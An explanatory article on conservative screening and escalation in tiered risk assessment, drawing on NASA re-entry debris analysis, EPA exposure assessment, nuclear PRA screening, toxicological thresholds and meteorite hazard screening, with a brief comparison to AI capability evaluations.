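# Conservative screening and escalation to detailed analysis in tiered risk assessment

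## What is a conservative screen, and why is it followed by a detailed analysis?

A conservative screen is a quick, simple risk calculation that is deliberately biased towards overstating the danger. Regulators and engineers use screens when they have more cases than they can study closely. If a case looks acceptable even under pessimistic assumptions, they don't analyse it further. Every other case gets a slower, more realistic analysis. This practice is called tiered risk assessment. Each *tier* is a level of analysis, and later tiers are less pessimistic and more realistic but take more work. Nuclear, chemical and aerospace safety all rely on tiered assessment, and companies that build advanced AI models now sort their models in a partly similar way.

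### NASA's check on falling satellites

A satellite left in a low orbit gradually sinks into the atmosphere and breaks up. Most of it burns away, but parts made of titanium, stainless steel or other metals with high melting points can reach the ground. NASA's *Process for Limiting Orbital Debris* (2021), the technical standard for the agency's own missions, requires the expected number of casualties from an uncontrolled re-entry to be less than 0.0001, which engineers usually write as a risk of 1 in 10,000. Any piece that lands with more than 15 joules of energy counts as capable of injuring someone.

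The arithmetic is short once an analyst knows which pieces survive. Each surviving piece *i*, with an average cross-section of A_i square metres, endangers a patch of ground larger than itself, because a person has width too. NASA adds these patches together to get the debris casualty area:

D_A = Σ (0.6 + √A_i)²

The 0.6 metres stands for the person, so even a fragment of negligible size adds 0.36 square metres. The expected number of casualties is then the casualty area times P_D, the average population density under the orbit:

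E = D_A × P_D

NASA has two programs for predicting which pieces of a satellite survive reentry. NASA's *Debris Reentry*, a short public explainer, describes the Debris Assessment Software (DAS) as conservative and easy to use, and the Object Reentry Survival Analysis Tool (ORSAT) as more accurate but requiring trained operators. Project teams run DAS themselves. They list the satellite's components with their materials, masses and dimensions, and approximate each one as a sphere, cylinder, box or flat plate. The program simulates the satellite breaking apart at an altitude of 78 kilometres and tracks each component as it falls. If a casing melts, the program then tracks the parts inside it separately.

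DAS is simple because it leaves out much of the physics. *Debris Assessment Software User's Guide* (Ostrom, Liou and colleagues, 2025) describes two such simplifications. Every newly exposed part starts at 300 kelvin, about room temperature, even if it has spent part of the descent inside a hot casing. Each part then either melts completely or lands at its original size. Both simplifications tend to raise the risk estimate, since a colder part needs more heat to melt and a partly melted part would endanger less ground than a whole one.

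ORSAT restores much of that physics. *Design for Minimum Casualty Area* (Ostrom, Marichalar and colleagues, 2021) explains that it can divide a component into a mesh of small elements, track the heat passing between them and remove each element as it melts, so that only what remains reaches the ground. Using it this way requires expertise, because the analyst has to decide how to divide every component into nodes and layers, and a spacecraft may have scores of components.

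The two programs can give very different results for aluminium honeycomb panels. Aluminium melts easily, and parts made of it generally burn up high in the atmosphere. But *DAS Reentry Survivability Analysis*, a set of NASA training slides, says that DAS often predicts these panels will survive because its heating model is limited, and that they then require a better analysis.

Under NASA's rule, a satellite complies if a properly performed DAS run puts the risk at or below 1 in 10,000, and no further analysis is needed. If the run gives a higher figure, NASA says the satellite "may still be compliant", and specialists must run ORSAT to get a more accurate estimate.

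### Why a pass settles the matter and a failure does not

The rule treats the two results differently because an overestimate is informative in only one direction. Write R for the true risk, U for the screen's estimate and L for the limit. The designers of the screen choose assumptions that keep U at or above R. If U falls below L, then

R ≤ U < L

and the satellite is within the limit, however crude the calculation was. If U comes out above L, nothing follows about R. Suppose DAS puts a satellite at 1 in 5,000. The true risk could be 1 in 6,000, which breaks NASA's limit, or 1 in 50,000, which meets it comfortably.

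A screen can clear a case or flag it for closer analysis, but it can't establish that the case is dangerous. DAS labels each object compliant or non-compliant and shows the non-compliant ones in red, which a newcomer could easily mistake for a final finding. *Object Reentry Survival Analysis Tool*, NASA's page on ORSAT, more accurately describes a satellite that fails in DAS as "possibly non-compliant".

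This reasoning depends on U being at least as large as R, and a pessimistic heating model cannot guarantee that by itself. If an analyst forgets to enter a titanium tank, DAS will give a reassuringly low risk estimate whatever it assumes about heating. This is why the standard refers to a *properly performed* run. In the user's guide, Ostrom and colleagues ask analysts to account for at least 90% of the satellite's re-entering mass, unless there is good reason not to, and to list every component heavier than 50 grams.

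Their claim for the program is also slightly weaker than the inequality. They write that DAS will flag all missions that *clearly* violate the requirement and may also flag some borderline missions that meet it, which leaves open whether it will flag a mission just over the limit. NASA describes DAS as only "somewhat conservative", by a margin that varies with the vehicle and its materials. DAS therefore tends to estimate more risk than a best estimate would, but it isn't a bounding analysis, whose result is at least as bad as every credible outcome.

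ORSAT does not give R itself either. The National Research Council's *Hazards Posed by Reentry of Orbital Debris* (2011), part of an outside review of NASA's debris programmes, found that ORSAT gave single numbers with no confidence bounds, even though re-entries can vary widely. The reviewers asked NASA to add uncertainty estimates to both programs. Without them, a project manager who sees a result of, say, 1 in 11,000 cannot tell whether it is safely within the limit.

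### What happened to a satellite that failed

For the Imaging X-ray Polarimetry Explorer (IXPE), a NASA space telescope, the more detailed analysis confirmed a problem. IXPE had no propulsion system, so operators could not steer it into an empty stretch of ocean at the end of its life. An early estimate put the casualty risk at nearly 1 in 3,000, more than three times the limit.

Much of the risk came from the telescope's three mirror modules. In each module, an aluminium frame held 24 nested nickel-cobalt shells in place, and in both DAS and ORSAT all 72 shells reached the ground separately. By the formula above, 72 separate pieces have a casualty area of at least 26 square metres, even without counting the size of the shells. The engineers replaced the aluminium part with stainless steel. More metal would survive, but each module would come down as a single object. They also replaced eight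 large steel-cased battery cells, all of which had survived in the analysis, with 128 small ones that burn up completely.

One improvement required no new hardware. In the 2018 and 2019 analyses, the holders for the telescope's calibration sources survived. Analysts then checked the material properties and entered those of the holders as built, and in the revised analysis the holders burned up. This removed them from the risk estimate, although the physical risk from them had not changed.

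In the final ORSAT analysis, 89 objects reached the ground, but about 80 of them were thermal straps that landed with too little energy to count. Nine pieces exceeded 15 joules, giving a casualty area of 5.9 square metres and a risk of 1 in 13,300. Those figures imply an average of about 13 people per square kilometre under the orbit. At that density, the risk limit would allow a casualty area of just under 8 square metres. Reanalysis accounts for only part of the drop in risk from 1 in 3,000, because the mission had also changed its planned orbit.

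In their account of IXPE, Ostrom and colleagues list four responses to a failed DAS run: a less conservative analysis in ORSAT, a change of orbit, a steered re-entry, or a redesign so that less debris survives. They prefer the redesign. A detailed analysis is still useful to a team that expects to redesign, because it identifies the parts worth changing.

### Two kinds of error

*Escalation* is the move from a lower tier to a more detailed one, and a *trigger* is a condition, set in advance, that requires it. In NASA's procedure, the main trigger is a DAS result above 1 in 10,000. A trigger can also be a feature of the case rather than its score. According to the training slides, objects with complex shapes and several materials typically need the more detailed model because simple shapes represent them poorly.

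A screen can make two kinds of error. A *missed hazard* is a case that the screen clears but a detailed analysis would not. A *needless escalation* is a case that the screen sends on and the detailed analysis then clears, such as a satellite that fails in DAS only because of its honeycomb panels and passes in ORSAT. Both definitions use the detailed analysis as the standard because the true answer is seldom known. For example, NASA knows of no casualty from a re-entering spacecraft to date, so nobody can compare predicted injuries with actual ones.

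The two errors have very different consequences. A needless escalation takes up specialists' time and may delay a project, but the detailed analysis corrects the mistake. If the screen misses a hazard, no second analysis follows to catch it, because work stops once a case is cleared. The harm then falls on the people under the debris, who had no part in choosing the screen.

Missed hazards are also harder to count than needless escalations. Each needless escalation leaves a record of a failed screen followed by a passed analysis, so an organisation can add them up. To find its missed hazards, it would have to run the detailed analysis on cases it has already cleared, which it ordinarily has no reason to do. The visible evidence will therefore tend to suggest that a screen is too strict, whether or not it is.

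This difference in consequences is why screens are biased towards pessimism, but it does not determine how strong the bias should be. A screen that sent every satellite to ORSAT would never miss a hazard, but it would save no work.

### Why not analyse everything in detail?

Chemical regulators screen first because they have far too many cases to study each one in full. Canada's programme for existing chemicals has had to consider 23,000 substances, and a full study of each would take money, as well as data that often do not exist. An agency with only a handful of cases could skip the screen.

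The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives this reason for tiers. Its *Exposure Assessment Tools by Tiers and Types*, an online guide for people who estimate human contact with pollutants, quotes the agency's 1992 guidelines, which advise assessors to balance the cost of adding detail against the benefit. EPA's *Guidelines for Human Exposure Assessment* (2019), which replaced the 1992 guidelines, keep the idea. They describe assessments ranging from rapid ones, which use few resources and are highly uncertain, to very complex ones, which minimise uncertainty at great expense.

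In a screening assessment, an assessor takes existing data, fills the gaps with default values and puts single numbers into a simple equation. The numbers represent someone with unusually high exposure, often a member of a sensitive group such as children. A refined assessment replaces the defaults with measurements from the site, and it may replace the single numbers with distributions to show how exposure varies between people. The agency also suggests testing which inputs most influence the screening result, so that the next round of work can focus on them.

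NASA's procedure has two tiers separated by a numerical limit, while EPA's is more open-ended. After each round, the EPA assessor asks whether the detail and confidence are sufficient for the purpose of the assessment, and does another round if not. The benefit of another round thus depends on the decision being made. If a crude overestimate is already far below any level of concern, a better estimate would cost money without changing the outcome. If it is above that level, a better estimate could spare a manufacturer a restriction that the true exposure does not justify, or give the regulator firm grounds for imposing one. EPA acknowledges that the process may also stop because data, time or money have run out.

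### The same problem in AI

Developers of advanced AI models also have to decide which models need close study. A *capability evaluation* tests what a model can do, for example whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. Where the harmful activity itself would be too dangerous or unlawful to try, evaluators use a *proxy task* as a substitute. *Elicitation* is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools or further training. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. DAS tends to overestimate surviving debris, whereas a quick test with little elicitation tends to underestimate ability, since a model may fail at a task it could manage with better tools or more attempts. A low score on such a test therefore gives less assurance than a pass in DAS, because the true value may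 be higher than the estimate and the inequality that clears a satellite no longer applies.

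## When can an assumption be called conservative?

An analyst has to know how an assumption affects the result before calling it conservative. *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), the Safety Case Forum's British guide for people who write nuclear safety assessments, defines conservatism as "being on the safe side". An analyst who sets a radiation dose above its best estimate is conservative in this sense. But this definition describes an intention, and an analyst who chooses every assumption with that intention can still calculate a risk that is too low.

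### The formal requirement

A screen's estimate U has to be at least as high as the true risk R in many cases, so let x stand for a single case, such as one satellite or one chemical. The screen is conservative over a set of cases D if

U(x) ≥ R(x) for every x in D

The set D is the screen's *domain of applicability*, the cases for which someone has shown it to be conservative. The inequality must hold for every case in D, because a screen could overestimate risk tenfold on average and still underestimate it for one chemical in twenty. Outside D the inequality may hold, but nobody has shown that it does, so a low estimate there does not justify clearing a case.

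This is slightly more than a screen strictly needs. To avoid missed hazards at a limit L, it is enough that

if R(x) > L, then U(x) > L

A screen that underestimated the risk of a very safe satellite by half would do no harm, because both figures would be far below the limit L. The stronger condition, U ≥ R, is still useful because it doesn't depend on L. If a regulator tightens the limit, a screen that meets this condition still works, whereas one that only sorts cases correctly at the old limit would have to be checked again.

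In some fields nobody can guarantee the inequality for every case, so analysts settle for a statistical guarantee that, for a case x drawn at random from D, the probability that U(x) is below R(x) is at most some small value.

In all of these versions, the nearest substitute for the unknown R(x) is a detailed best estimate, which the screen is meant to avoid. An analyst therefore needs grounds for believing that U is high enough without working out the best estimate for each case.

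### Three grades of pessimism

Nuclear engineers have a fairly detailed vocabulary for this. A probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant is a model that lists the events that could start an accident, traces how each could develop, and adds up how often the reactor core would be damaged. Because these models are very large, analysts use screening analyses to justify leaving out events that contribute almost nothing to the total. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) sort these analyses into three grades in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

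The most pessimistic kind is the *bounding analysis*, which puts an upper limit on the risk and includes the worst credible outcome. "Credible" means that experts could believe it and that it has a sound technical basis. For a fire in one room of a plant, an analyst could take the highest fire frequency, assume that every fire destroys all the equipment in the room, and ignore any benefit from sprinklers. Drouin and colleagues require the analysis to bound both how bad the outcome is and how likely it is, whereas the engineering standard for these models defines bounding by severity alone. They let the analyst skip the frequency when the aim is only to dismiss an event. If an explosion could not damage the plant's equipment under any credible conditions, the analyst does not need to work out how often it would happen.

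A *conservative* analysis that isn't bounding gives a higher risk than a best estimate would, though perhaps not the highest credible one. For example, a bounding analysis sets the probability that operators fail to do what they should at 1, while a merely conservative one sets it above the realistic value but below 1. A 2013 NRC draft gave 0.3 as an example, but the final report dropped the number. An analyst may be pessimistic about frequency, consequences or both. If only one of them is pessimistic, the other must at least be realistic, because optimism about one offsets pessimism about the other.

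In the least pessimistic grade, the *realistic but limited* analysis, the analyst uses realistic methods on part of the problem and adds detail only as needed. If the event that starts an accident is rare enough, the work stops there. If not, the analyst looks at the separate sequences that could follow and may end up doing a full best-estimate analysis. The analyst does not deliberately push U above R at this grade, so a pass depends on how accurate the estimate is and how far it is from the limit. NRC reviewers therefore check whether the analysis is as realistic as the screening criterion requires.

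According to Drouin and colleagues, analysts generally remove pessimism from an assessment only until the result falls below the criterion. This saves work, but it gives an analyst who wants to drop an item a reason to keep relaxing assumptions, and each relaxation needs its own justification.

Drouin and colleagues reject defining a bounding value as a percentile of the possible results, such as the 95th, because an analyst would need a best-estimate analysis to find it. Where a distribution does exist for a single input, such as the frequency of an initiating event, an analyst can take its 95th percentile. Drouin and colleagues leave it to decision makers to judge whether that value counts as bounding or only as conservative.

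### What reviewers look for

A grade describes how pessimistic an analysis is meant to be, but a reviewer still has to decide whether it is that pessimistic. Drouin and colleagues require every conservative screening analysis to address whether it considers all the relevant impacts, how frequent the scenario is, and how well the analysis suits the decision.

They illustrate completeness with a broken pipe. In a loss-of-coolant accident, water escapes from the reactor's cooling system through a break. Suppose the plant's risk model leaves these accidents out, and an analyst covers them with a conservative analysis of breaks between 8 and 24 inches across. The analysis isn't bounding, because a smaller or larger break could have a worse outcome. Even the most pessimistic assumptions about breaks within the range would not make it bounding.

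An analyst can understate frequency when one scenario represents many. Suppose an analyst divides large breaks into ten sizes, each expected once in a million years, and analyses only the worst. To represent all ten, that scenario needs their combined frequency of once in 100,000 years. Using the frequency of one size alone would understate the risk by up to a factor of ten, even though the analysis appears to assume the worst. Under the report's rule, the frequency must be at least the highest credible total for the whole range of impacts.

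Fit concerns whether a case falls within the screen's domain of applicability, which can change long after the case has passed. For example, an analyst may drop tornadoes from the model because barriers protect the plant from flying debris, but the assumption becomes false if workers temporarily move one of the barriers. A hazard that is negligible while the reactor runs at full power may also matter during a shutdown, so Drouin and colleagues want analysts to apply the screening criteria separately to each mode of operation. Analysts must also confirm that any proposed modification to the plant doesn't undermine the reasons for earlier screening decisions.

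### Pessimistic inputs with optimistic results

Whether a high input value is pessimistic depends on how the risk varies with that input. The true risk can be written as a function of one input, R = f(θ). If f rises steadily with θ, a high value of θ is pessimistic. If f rises and then falls, the highest value may give one of the lowest risks. Such functions are called non-monotonic, and there are many in safety analysis.

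For the mirror modules of the IXPE telescope, for example, assuming that a module's aluminium frame survives re-entry would underestimate the risk, even though more metal would then reach the ground. A surviving frame keeps the 24 shells together, whereas a melted one releases them as separate pieces with a casualty area of at least 8.6 square metres. A single object would need a cross-section of about 5.5 square metres to have the same casualty area.

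A large pipe break empties the cooling system faster than a small one, but the pressure also drops quickly, and low-pressure emergency pumps can then force water in. With a smaller break, the pressure may stay too high for those pumps. The NRC's 2013 draft mentioned only breaks larger than 24 inches as possibly worse than those in the analysed range, but the final report also includes small breaks.

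Likewise, the most severe flood does not necessarily pose the greatest risk once frequency is included. Drouin and colleagues warn against dismissing all floods on the grounds that the very large flood the plant was designed for is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flood of that size comes once in a million years and always damages the core, while a smaller flood comes once in a hundred years and damages the core one time in a thousand. The smaller flood causes core damage once in 100,000 years on average, ten times as often as the larger one.

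The same accident can also call for opposite assumptions. When a pipe breaks in a pressurised water reactor, emergency pumps inject cold water. An engineer checking whether the fuel will overheat should assume that the pumps deliver very little. But cold water also chills the steel reactor vessel, and a vessel made brittle by years of radiation may crack if it cools suddenly under pressure. An engineer checking for cracking should therefore assume that the pumps deliver plenty. The NRC has a separate screening criterion for this danger, called pressurised thermal shock. The criterion uses a measure of the temperature at which the vessel's steel becomes brittle, and the supporting analyses contained conservative assumptions intended to make the results bounding for any pressurised water reactor.

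A single set of conservative starting conditions may not give a conservative result for every safety criterion, according to SSG-2, the International Atomic Energy Agency's guide to calculating how a nuclear plant responds to specified accidents. Analysts should therefore choose the conditions separately for each accident and each criterion.

Pessimistic assumptions can also cancel each other. Suppose that damage depends on the mismatch between two quantities, a and b, so that

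damage = (a − b)²

and both start at zero. Raising a to 1 increases the damage from 0 to 1, and so does raising b to 1. An analyst who tried them one at a time would conclude that a high value of either is pessimistic. With both at 1, the damage is zero again. The IAEA warns of this kind of cancellation, and it also cautions that tests of one input at a time can mislead because they may miss what happens when several inputs change together.

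In SSG-2, the IAEA warns that some conservative assumptions lead to misleading sequences of events and unrealistic timescales for an accident, and that an assumption may stop being conservative partway through. A conservative computer program can even hide a physical effect. In the satellite example, once an analyst has assumed that the frame survives, there is no reason for the program to follow the shells separately, so the worse outcome never appears in its output. A reactor accident has many more such branches, because temperatures and pressures determine which safety systems start and when.

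Early nuclear safety analysts commonly used pessimistic physical models and pessimistic plant conditions, partly to compensate for what they didn't know. The IAEA now describes that approach as rarely used, and suggests it only where scientific knowledge and experimental support are limited. Analysts more often put pessimistic inputs into a realistic program, or use mostly realistic inputs and calculate the uncertainty. The IAEA still classes these two methods as conservative. It also advises checking with a best-estimate calculation that quantifies uncertainty, at least for selected scenarios of particular importance.

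### The threshold of toxicological concern

Toxicologists often have to assess a chemical when they know little beyond its structure. They have no reliable equation for deriving a safe dose from that structure, so they rely on the known effects of other chemicals. The *threshold of toxicological concern* is a daily exposure below which harm is unlikely, even for a chemical that nobody has tested thoroughly. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) web page *Threshold of toxicological concern* presents using this threshold as an initial assessment that can show whether a substance needs a comprehensive one.

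*Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019) explains how toxicologists derived the main limits. They began with a database of 2,941 *no-observed-adverse-effect levels* for 613 chemicals. Each level is the highest dose in an animal study that produced no harmful effect. For each chemical they kept the most cautious value, from the most sensitive species, sex and type of effect. If the study was too short to represent long-term exposure, they divided the value by three.

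They then sorted the chemicals into the three Cramer classes, named after the lead author of a scheme of 33 questions, mostly about chemical structure. Class I contains simple structures that the body readily breaks down. Class III contains structures that suggest toxicity or at least give no strong reason to presume safety, and Class II lies in between. Within each class the toxicologists found the 5th percentile, the dose that was harmless for all but the most toxic 5% of chemicals. Finally they divided it by 100, the usual safety factor for applying animal results to people:

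limit = (5th percentile of the no-effect doses in the class) ÷ 100

For Class III, the 5th percentile is 0.15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, which gives a limit of 1.5 micrograms per kilogram per day. Two groups of more dangerous substances have their own limits.

| Group of substances | Chemicals in the main database | Limit, micrograms per kg of body weight per day |
|---|---|---|
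| Cramer Class I | 137 | 30 |
| Cramer Class II | 28 | 9 |
| Cramer Class III | 448 | 1.5 |
| Organophosphates and carbamates | separate analysis | 0.3 |
| Possible DNA-damaging mutagens or carcinogens | separate cancer database | 0.0025 |

An assessor estimates how much of the substance people consume and compares the estimate with the limit for the substance's group. If the estimate is below the limit, the probability of harm is low. If it is above, More and colleagues require another method before anyone draws a conclusion, so failing the screen leaves the question open, as it does for a satellite.

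The derivation makes the limits conservative but not bounding. For a chemical whose no-effect dose is exactly at the 5th percentile, a full assessment with the standard factor of 100 would set the same limit as the screen. For the most toxic 5% of the database, a full assessment would set a lower limit, so if people's intake fell between the two limits, the screen would clear a case that a full assessment would not. This applies to about 22 of the 448 chemicals in Class III. Class II has only 28 chemicals, so its 5th percentile depends on the one or two most toxic. For this reason, EFSA's scientific committee recommended in 2012 that assessors treat Class II substances as Class III, but a later expert workshop kept the class.

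The screen also depends on putting a chemical in the right class. More and colleagues note that programmers added five rules to one version of the classification software because the original rules had placed several fairly toxic substances in Class I or II. Such a mistake can raise the limit up to twentyfold.

Some kinds of substance should not go through the screen. A limit based on past chemicals applies to a new chemical only if that chemical is reasonably similar to them. Organophosphates, a family that includes many insecticides, were too different for the ordinary Class III limit. Their 5th percentile was about ten times lower than that of other substances toxic to the nervous system. Toxicologists had enough data to give them a separate limit, which is one fifth of the Class III limit. Where toxicologists can't set a separate limit, it is safer to exclude the class and assess each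 substance by other means.

Eastern Research Group's *Evaluating, Testing, and Reporting of Alternative Risk Assessment Methods (ARAM) Phase II* (2015), a consultant's report for the Minnesota Department of Health, lists the substances excluded from a related screen of drinking-water contaminants: metals, nanomaterials, polymers, radioactive substances, compounds designed to act as hormones, and substances that build up strongly in living things. Excluding the last group makes sense because a small daily intake can eventually become a large amount in the body, and a limit derived from chemicals that the body clears quickly may be much too high. EFSA's guidance has its own exclusion categories. It also rules out the screen when there are enough data for a proper assessment, or when European food law requires a company to submit such data.

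The Minnesota consultants checked the thresholds against the department's drinking-water values for individual chemicals. They converted each daily limit into a concentration in water, allowing for a high water intake relative to body weight and for exposure from other sources. The Class III limit became about 1 microgram per litre. A threshold counted as protective if the department's value for the chemical was higher. This was true for 44 of 50 chemicals with effects other than cancer, 12 of 16 carcinogens, and 15 of 23 pesticides and related compounds that interfere with the nerve enzyme cholinesterase. Eastern Research Group judged these results inadequate and dropped the method.

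EFSA's scientific committee, by contrast, considers this method's use of the Cramer classes conservative and protective of health. Part of the disagreement may come from the test. The chemicals tested included some that the exclusion list would have removed, such as substances that build up in the body, and the values for the 23 pesticides came from the department's rapid assessments, which may have been cautious. Chance alone doesn't explain the result very well, because if the threshold failed for 5% of chemicals, six or more failures among 50 random ones would happen about 4% of the time. But the 50 were hardly random. A health department presumably works out detailed values for contaminants it is already concerned about, and a limit that suits chemicals in general may not suit those.

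### Ways to show that a screen is conservative

The surest way to show that an assumption is conservative is to set it at a physical or logical limit. A probability can't exceed 1, and a tank can't release more than it contains, so an analyst who uses these values needs no data on how often operators make mistakes or how much usually leaks. However, the result may be so high that hardly anything passes the screen, and the limit covers only the failures included in the model. For example, setting the probability of human error to 1 accounts for operators who never open the right valve, but not for operators who open a wrong valve that the analyst forgot to list.

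Another way to show that an assumption is conservative is to prove that the risk moves in only one direction as each input changes. If the risk never falls when any input rises, and the analyst has an upper limit for each input, then a single calculation using all the upper limits gives a risk at least as high as any combination below them. This argument works well for the simple exposure equations used in chemical screening. The estimated dose rises with the pollutant's concentration and the amount of water a person drinks, and falls with body weight, so an assessor can tell that high values are conservative for the first two and low values for body weight.

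NASA's formula for casualty area offers a small proof of the same kind. Suppose that an object with cross-section A breaks into two pieces with cross-sections A₁ and A₂ that add up to A. The casualty area changes by

0.36 + 1.2 × (√A₁ + √A₂ − √A)

The expression in brackets is never negative, so the change is always positive. Breaking up therefore always endangers more ground, provided that the analyst counts every piece, including those too light to injure anyone. For a given list of parts, assuming that everything breaks up and that every piece reaches the ground is conservative. Assuming only that everything reaches the ground is not conservative, as the mirror frames showed.

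There may be no proof that a complicated computer model is conservative, so developers have to compare its results with something more reliable. If a program is meant to be conservative about a particular criterion, the IAEA asks them to show that it predicts worse consequences than experiments produce. The tests should ideally cover the full range of conditions in which people will use the program, and a report should record the range for which the program is valid. Where experiments are impossible, developers can compare a screen with detailed analyses of the same cases.

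How many comparisons are enough? Suppose that the screen misses a fraction p of cases, and that checkers draw n cases independently and at random. The probability that they find no miss at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p were large, a clean record would be surprising. To get an upper limit on p with 95% confidence, set this probability equal to 0.05 and solve:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit first falls below 5% at 59 clean checks. For large n, it is about 3/n.

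| Checks without a miss | Highest miss rate consistent with them, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

Even if twenty comparisons find no misses, the screen could still miss one case in seven. Ruling out rare misses takes many comparisons, and each one requires a detailed analysis.

The same arithmetic applies within a single nuclear safety analysis. The IAEA describes a typical requirement of at least 95% confidence that at least 95% of calculated results meet the safety criteria. If an analyst draws the uncertain inputs at random, runs the program 59 times and finds that every run meets a criterion, the analysis meets the requirement for that criterion.

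The meaning of the bound depends on which cases the checkers counted. If they analyse 59 satellites in detail, find three that break the limit, and see that the screen had flagged all three, they can conclude that misses make up less than 5% of all satellites. But they may care more about the share of dangerous satellites that the screen misses, and for that the formula gives an upper limit of 63%, because n is only 3. They can use all 59 satellites if they compare the two risk estimates directly, since they can check whether U ≥ R for safe satellites too. This works only if the screen errs in much the same way for safe and dangerous satellites.

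A screen and a detailed analysis can also contain the same error. If both use the same wrong melting point, comparing their results will not reveal it, however many cases are checked. The bound limits how often the detailed analysis would reverse the screen's result, which can differ from how often the screen is wrong.

Above all, the calculation assumes that future cases resemble past ones. Eastern Research Group states that, for its own screening values, the new chemical must be like a random draw from the chemicals in the data. New materials or a new type of design can break that assumption, and so can users who adjust a design until it passes the screen. If a NASA project team keeps adjusting its satellite until it passes the simple re-entry program, some of the changes will make the satellite safer, but others may only exploit places where the program's estimates are too low. The resulting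 designs are no longer a random sample, so 59 clean checks on earlier satellites don't put a limit on the miss rate among them.

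## What should trigger the move from screening to detailed analysis?

Analysts need rules for deciding which screening results they may act on. Nuclear engineers have written detailed rules for *external hazards*, such as floods, storms and aircraft crashes. *Screening and Prioritization of External Hazards*, an online guide from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), starts with a catalogue of about 68 hazards. Analysts work through the list in stages and remove each hazard they can justify excluding.

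*Methods for External Event Screening Quantification* (Ravindra and Banon, 1992), a report for the NRC, described three stages: initial screening, bounding analysis and detailed risk analysis. It reviewed the risk assessments published by then and found that, among external events, only earthquakes, floods, fires and extreme winds contributed more than a negligible amount to plant risk. Analysts now often repeat the screening with less pessimistic assumptions before moving to detailed analysis.

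### Core damage frequency and its limits

Most of the rules use *core damage frequency*, the number of times a year that analysts expect an accident to damage a reactor's core severely. For a single hazard,

core damage frequency = hazard frequency × conditional core damage probability

The conditional core damage probability is the chance of core damage if the hazard occurs. If a flood occurs once in 10,000 years (10⁻⁴ a year) and leads to core damage one time in a thousand, it contributes 10⁻⁷ a year to the core damage frequency. If a hazard comes in many sizes, the analyst does this calculation for each size and adds the results.

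Before calculating anything, analysts check whether they can drop the hazard on any of the four qualitative grounds that EPRI accepts. The hazard may be impossible at the site, such as a tsunami in the middle of a continent. It may develop so slowly that staff can protect the plant in time. Engineers may already have designed the plant for another hazard that is at least as severe. Or the hazard may be unable to damage any equipment needed for a safe shutdown, even at its greatest credible intensity. *Screening of External Hazards in Belgium* (Golovchuk and Van Opstal, 2018) applied similar criteria to 97 hazards at the country's two nuclear sites, starting with obvious cases such as permafrost and sandstorms.

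Authorities disagree about whether analysts can screen out a hazard because it meets the criteria in the NRC's Standard Review Plan, the agency's handbook for reviewing plants. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), an international survey, reports that the American engineering standard allows this. Drouin and colleagues reject compliance with the handbook as a qualitative ground for screening, because a plant can comply and still have a core damage frequency too high to pass a numerical test.

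If no qualitative ground for detailed analysis applies, the analyst needs numerical limits. Drouin and colleagues give examples, all expressed per year. An *initiating event* is one that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe. *Large early release frequency* is how often accidents release a lot of radioactivity before people nearby can leave.

| Item | Numerical limit | Further conditions |
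|---|---|---|
| External hazard | Core damage frequency below 10⁻⁶ | The estimate is demonstrably conservative |
| External hazard | Hazard frequency below 10⁻⁵ and conditional core damage probability below 0.1 | Both estimates are demonstrably conservative |
| Initiating event | Frequency below 10⁻⁶ | It is below 10% of the core damage frequency from internal events, and core damage would also require at least two independent sets of safety equipment to fail |
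| Initiating event | Frequency below 10⁻⁷ | It is below 1% of the core damage frequency from internal events, and the event neither breaches nor bypasses the containment nor damages the core directly |
| Initiating event | Frequency below 10⁻⁸ | None |
| Fire in one compartment | Core damage frequency below 10⁻⁷ and large early release frequency below 10⁻⁸ | All dropped compartments together stay below 5% of the core damage frequency from fires |

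The two limits for external hazards are consistent, since 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 is 10⁻⁶. The second can save work because the analyst only has to show that the hazard would cause core damage less than one time in ten, without calculating the precise probability. Both tests generally start from the *design-basis hazard*, the severity that the plant's designers had to allow for, so the analyst must also check that a smaller but more frequent event wouldn't fail the test.

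### A meteorite strike, step by step

In *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV Nuclear Power Plants*, Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues (2026) examine a hazard that analysts can easily dismiss for older plants but not for newer ones. They are engineers at Westinghouse, which makes the AP1000, one of the newer reactors.

None of the qualitative grounds disposes of meteorites. They can land anywhere, they don't develop slowly, and a large one could do more damage than anything the plant's designers allowed for. The next step is to estimate how often they strike. Fiely and colleagues use a formula for the number of objects wider than L kilometres that hit the Earth each year:

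frequency = 1.8368 × 10⁻⁶ × L^(−2.354)

This gives about 1.6 impacts a year for objects at least 3 metres across. The engineers allow for each impact's distance from the plant, because the crudest bounding analysis would assume that every impact destroys the plant, wherever it occurs, and the result would be useless.

They divide meteorites into 17 size ranges and use an impact simulator to find the distance at which the blast wind falls to 100 miles an hour. Any strike within that radius, they assume, damages the core. For the smallest objects, which could damage the plant only by a direct hit, they set the radius at 1 kilometre. The contribution from each size range is then

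impacts on Earth per year × π × radius² ÷ surface area of the Earth

The Earth's surface area is 5.1 × 10⁸ square kilometres. For objects 25 to 50 metres across, the calculation is 0.00873 × π × 24² ÷ (5.1 × 10⁸), which gives 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ a year. The table combines some of the size ranges.

| Diameter | Impacts on Earth per year | Damage radius | Damaging strikes on the plant per year |
|---|---|---|---|
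| 3–10 m | 1.5 | 1 km | 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10–25 m | 0.083 | 1 km | 0.05 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 25–50 m | 0.0087 | 24 km | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 50–100 m | 0.0017 | 22–26 km | 0.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100–1,500 m | 0.00041 | 50–400 km | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Over 1,500 m | 0.0000007 | 1,350 km | 0.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

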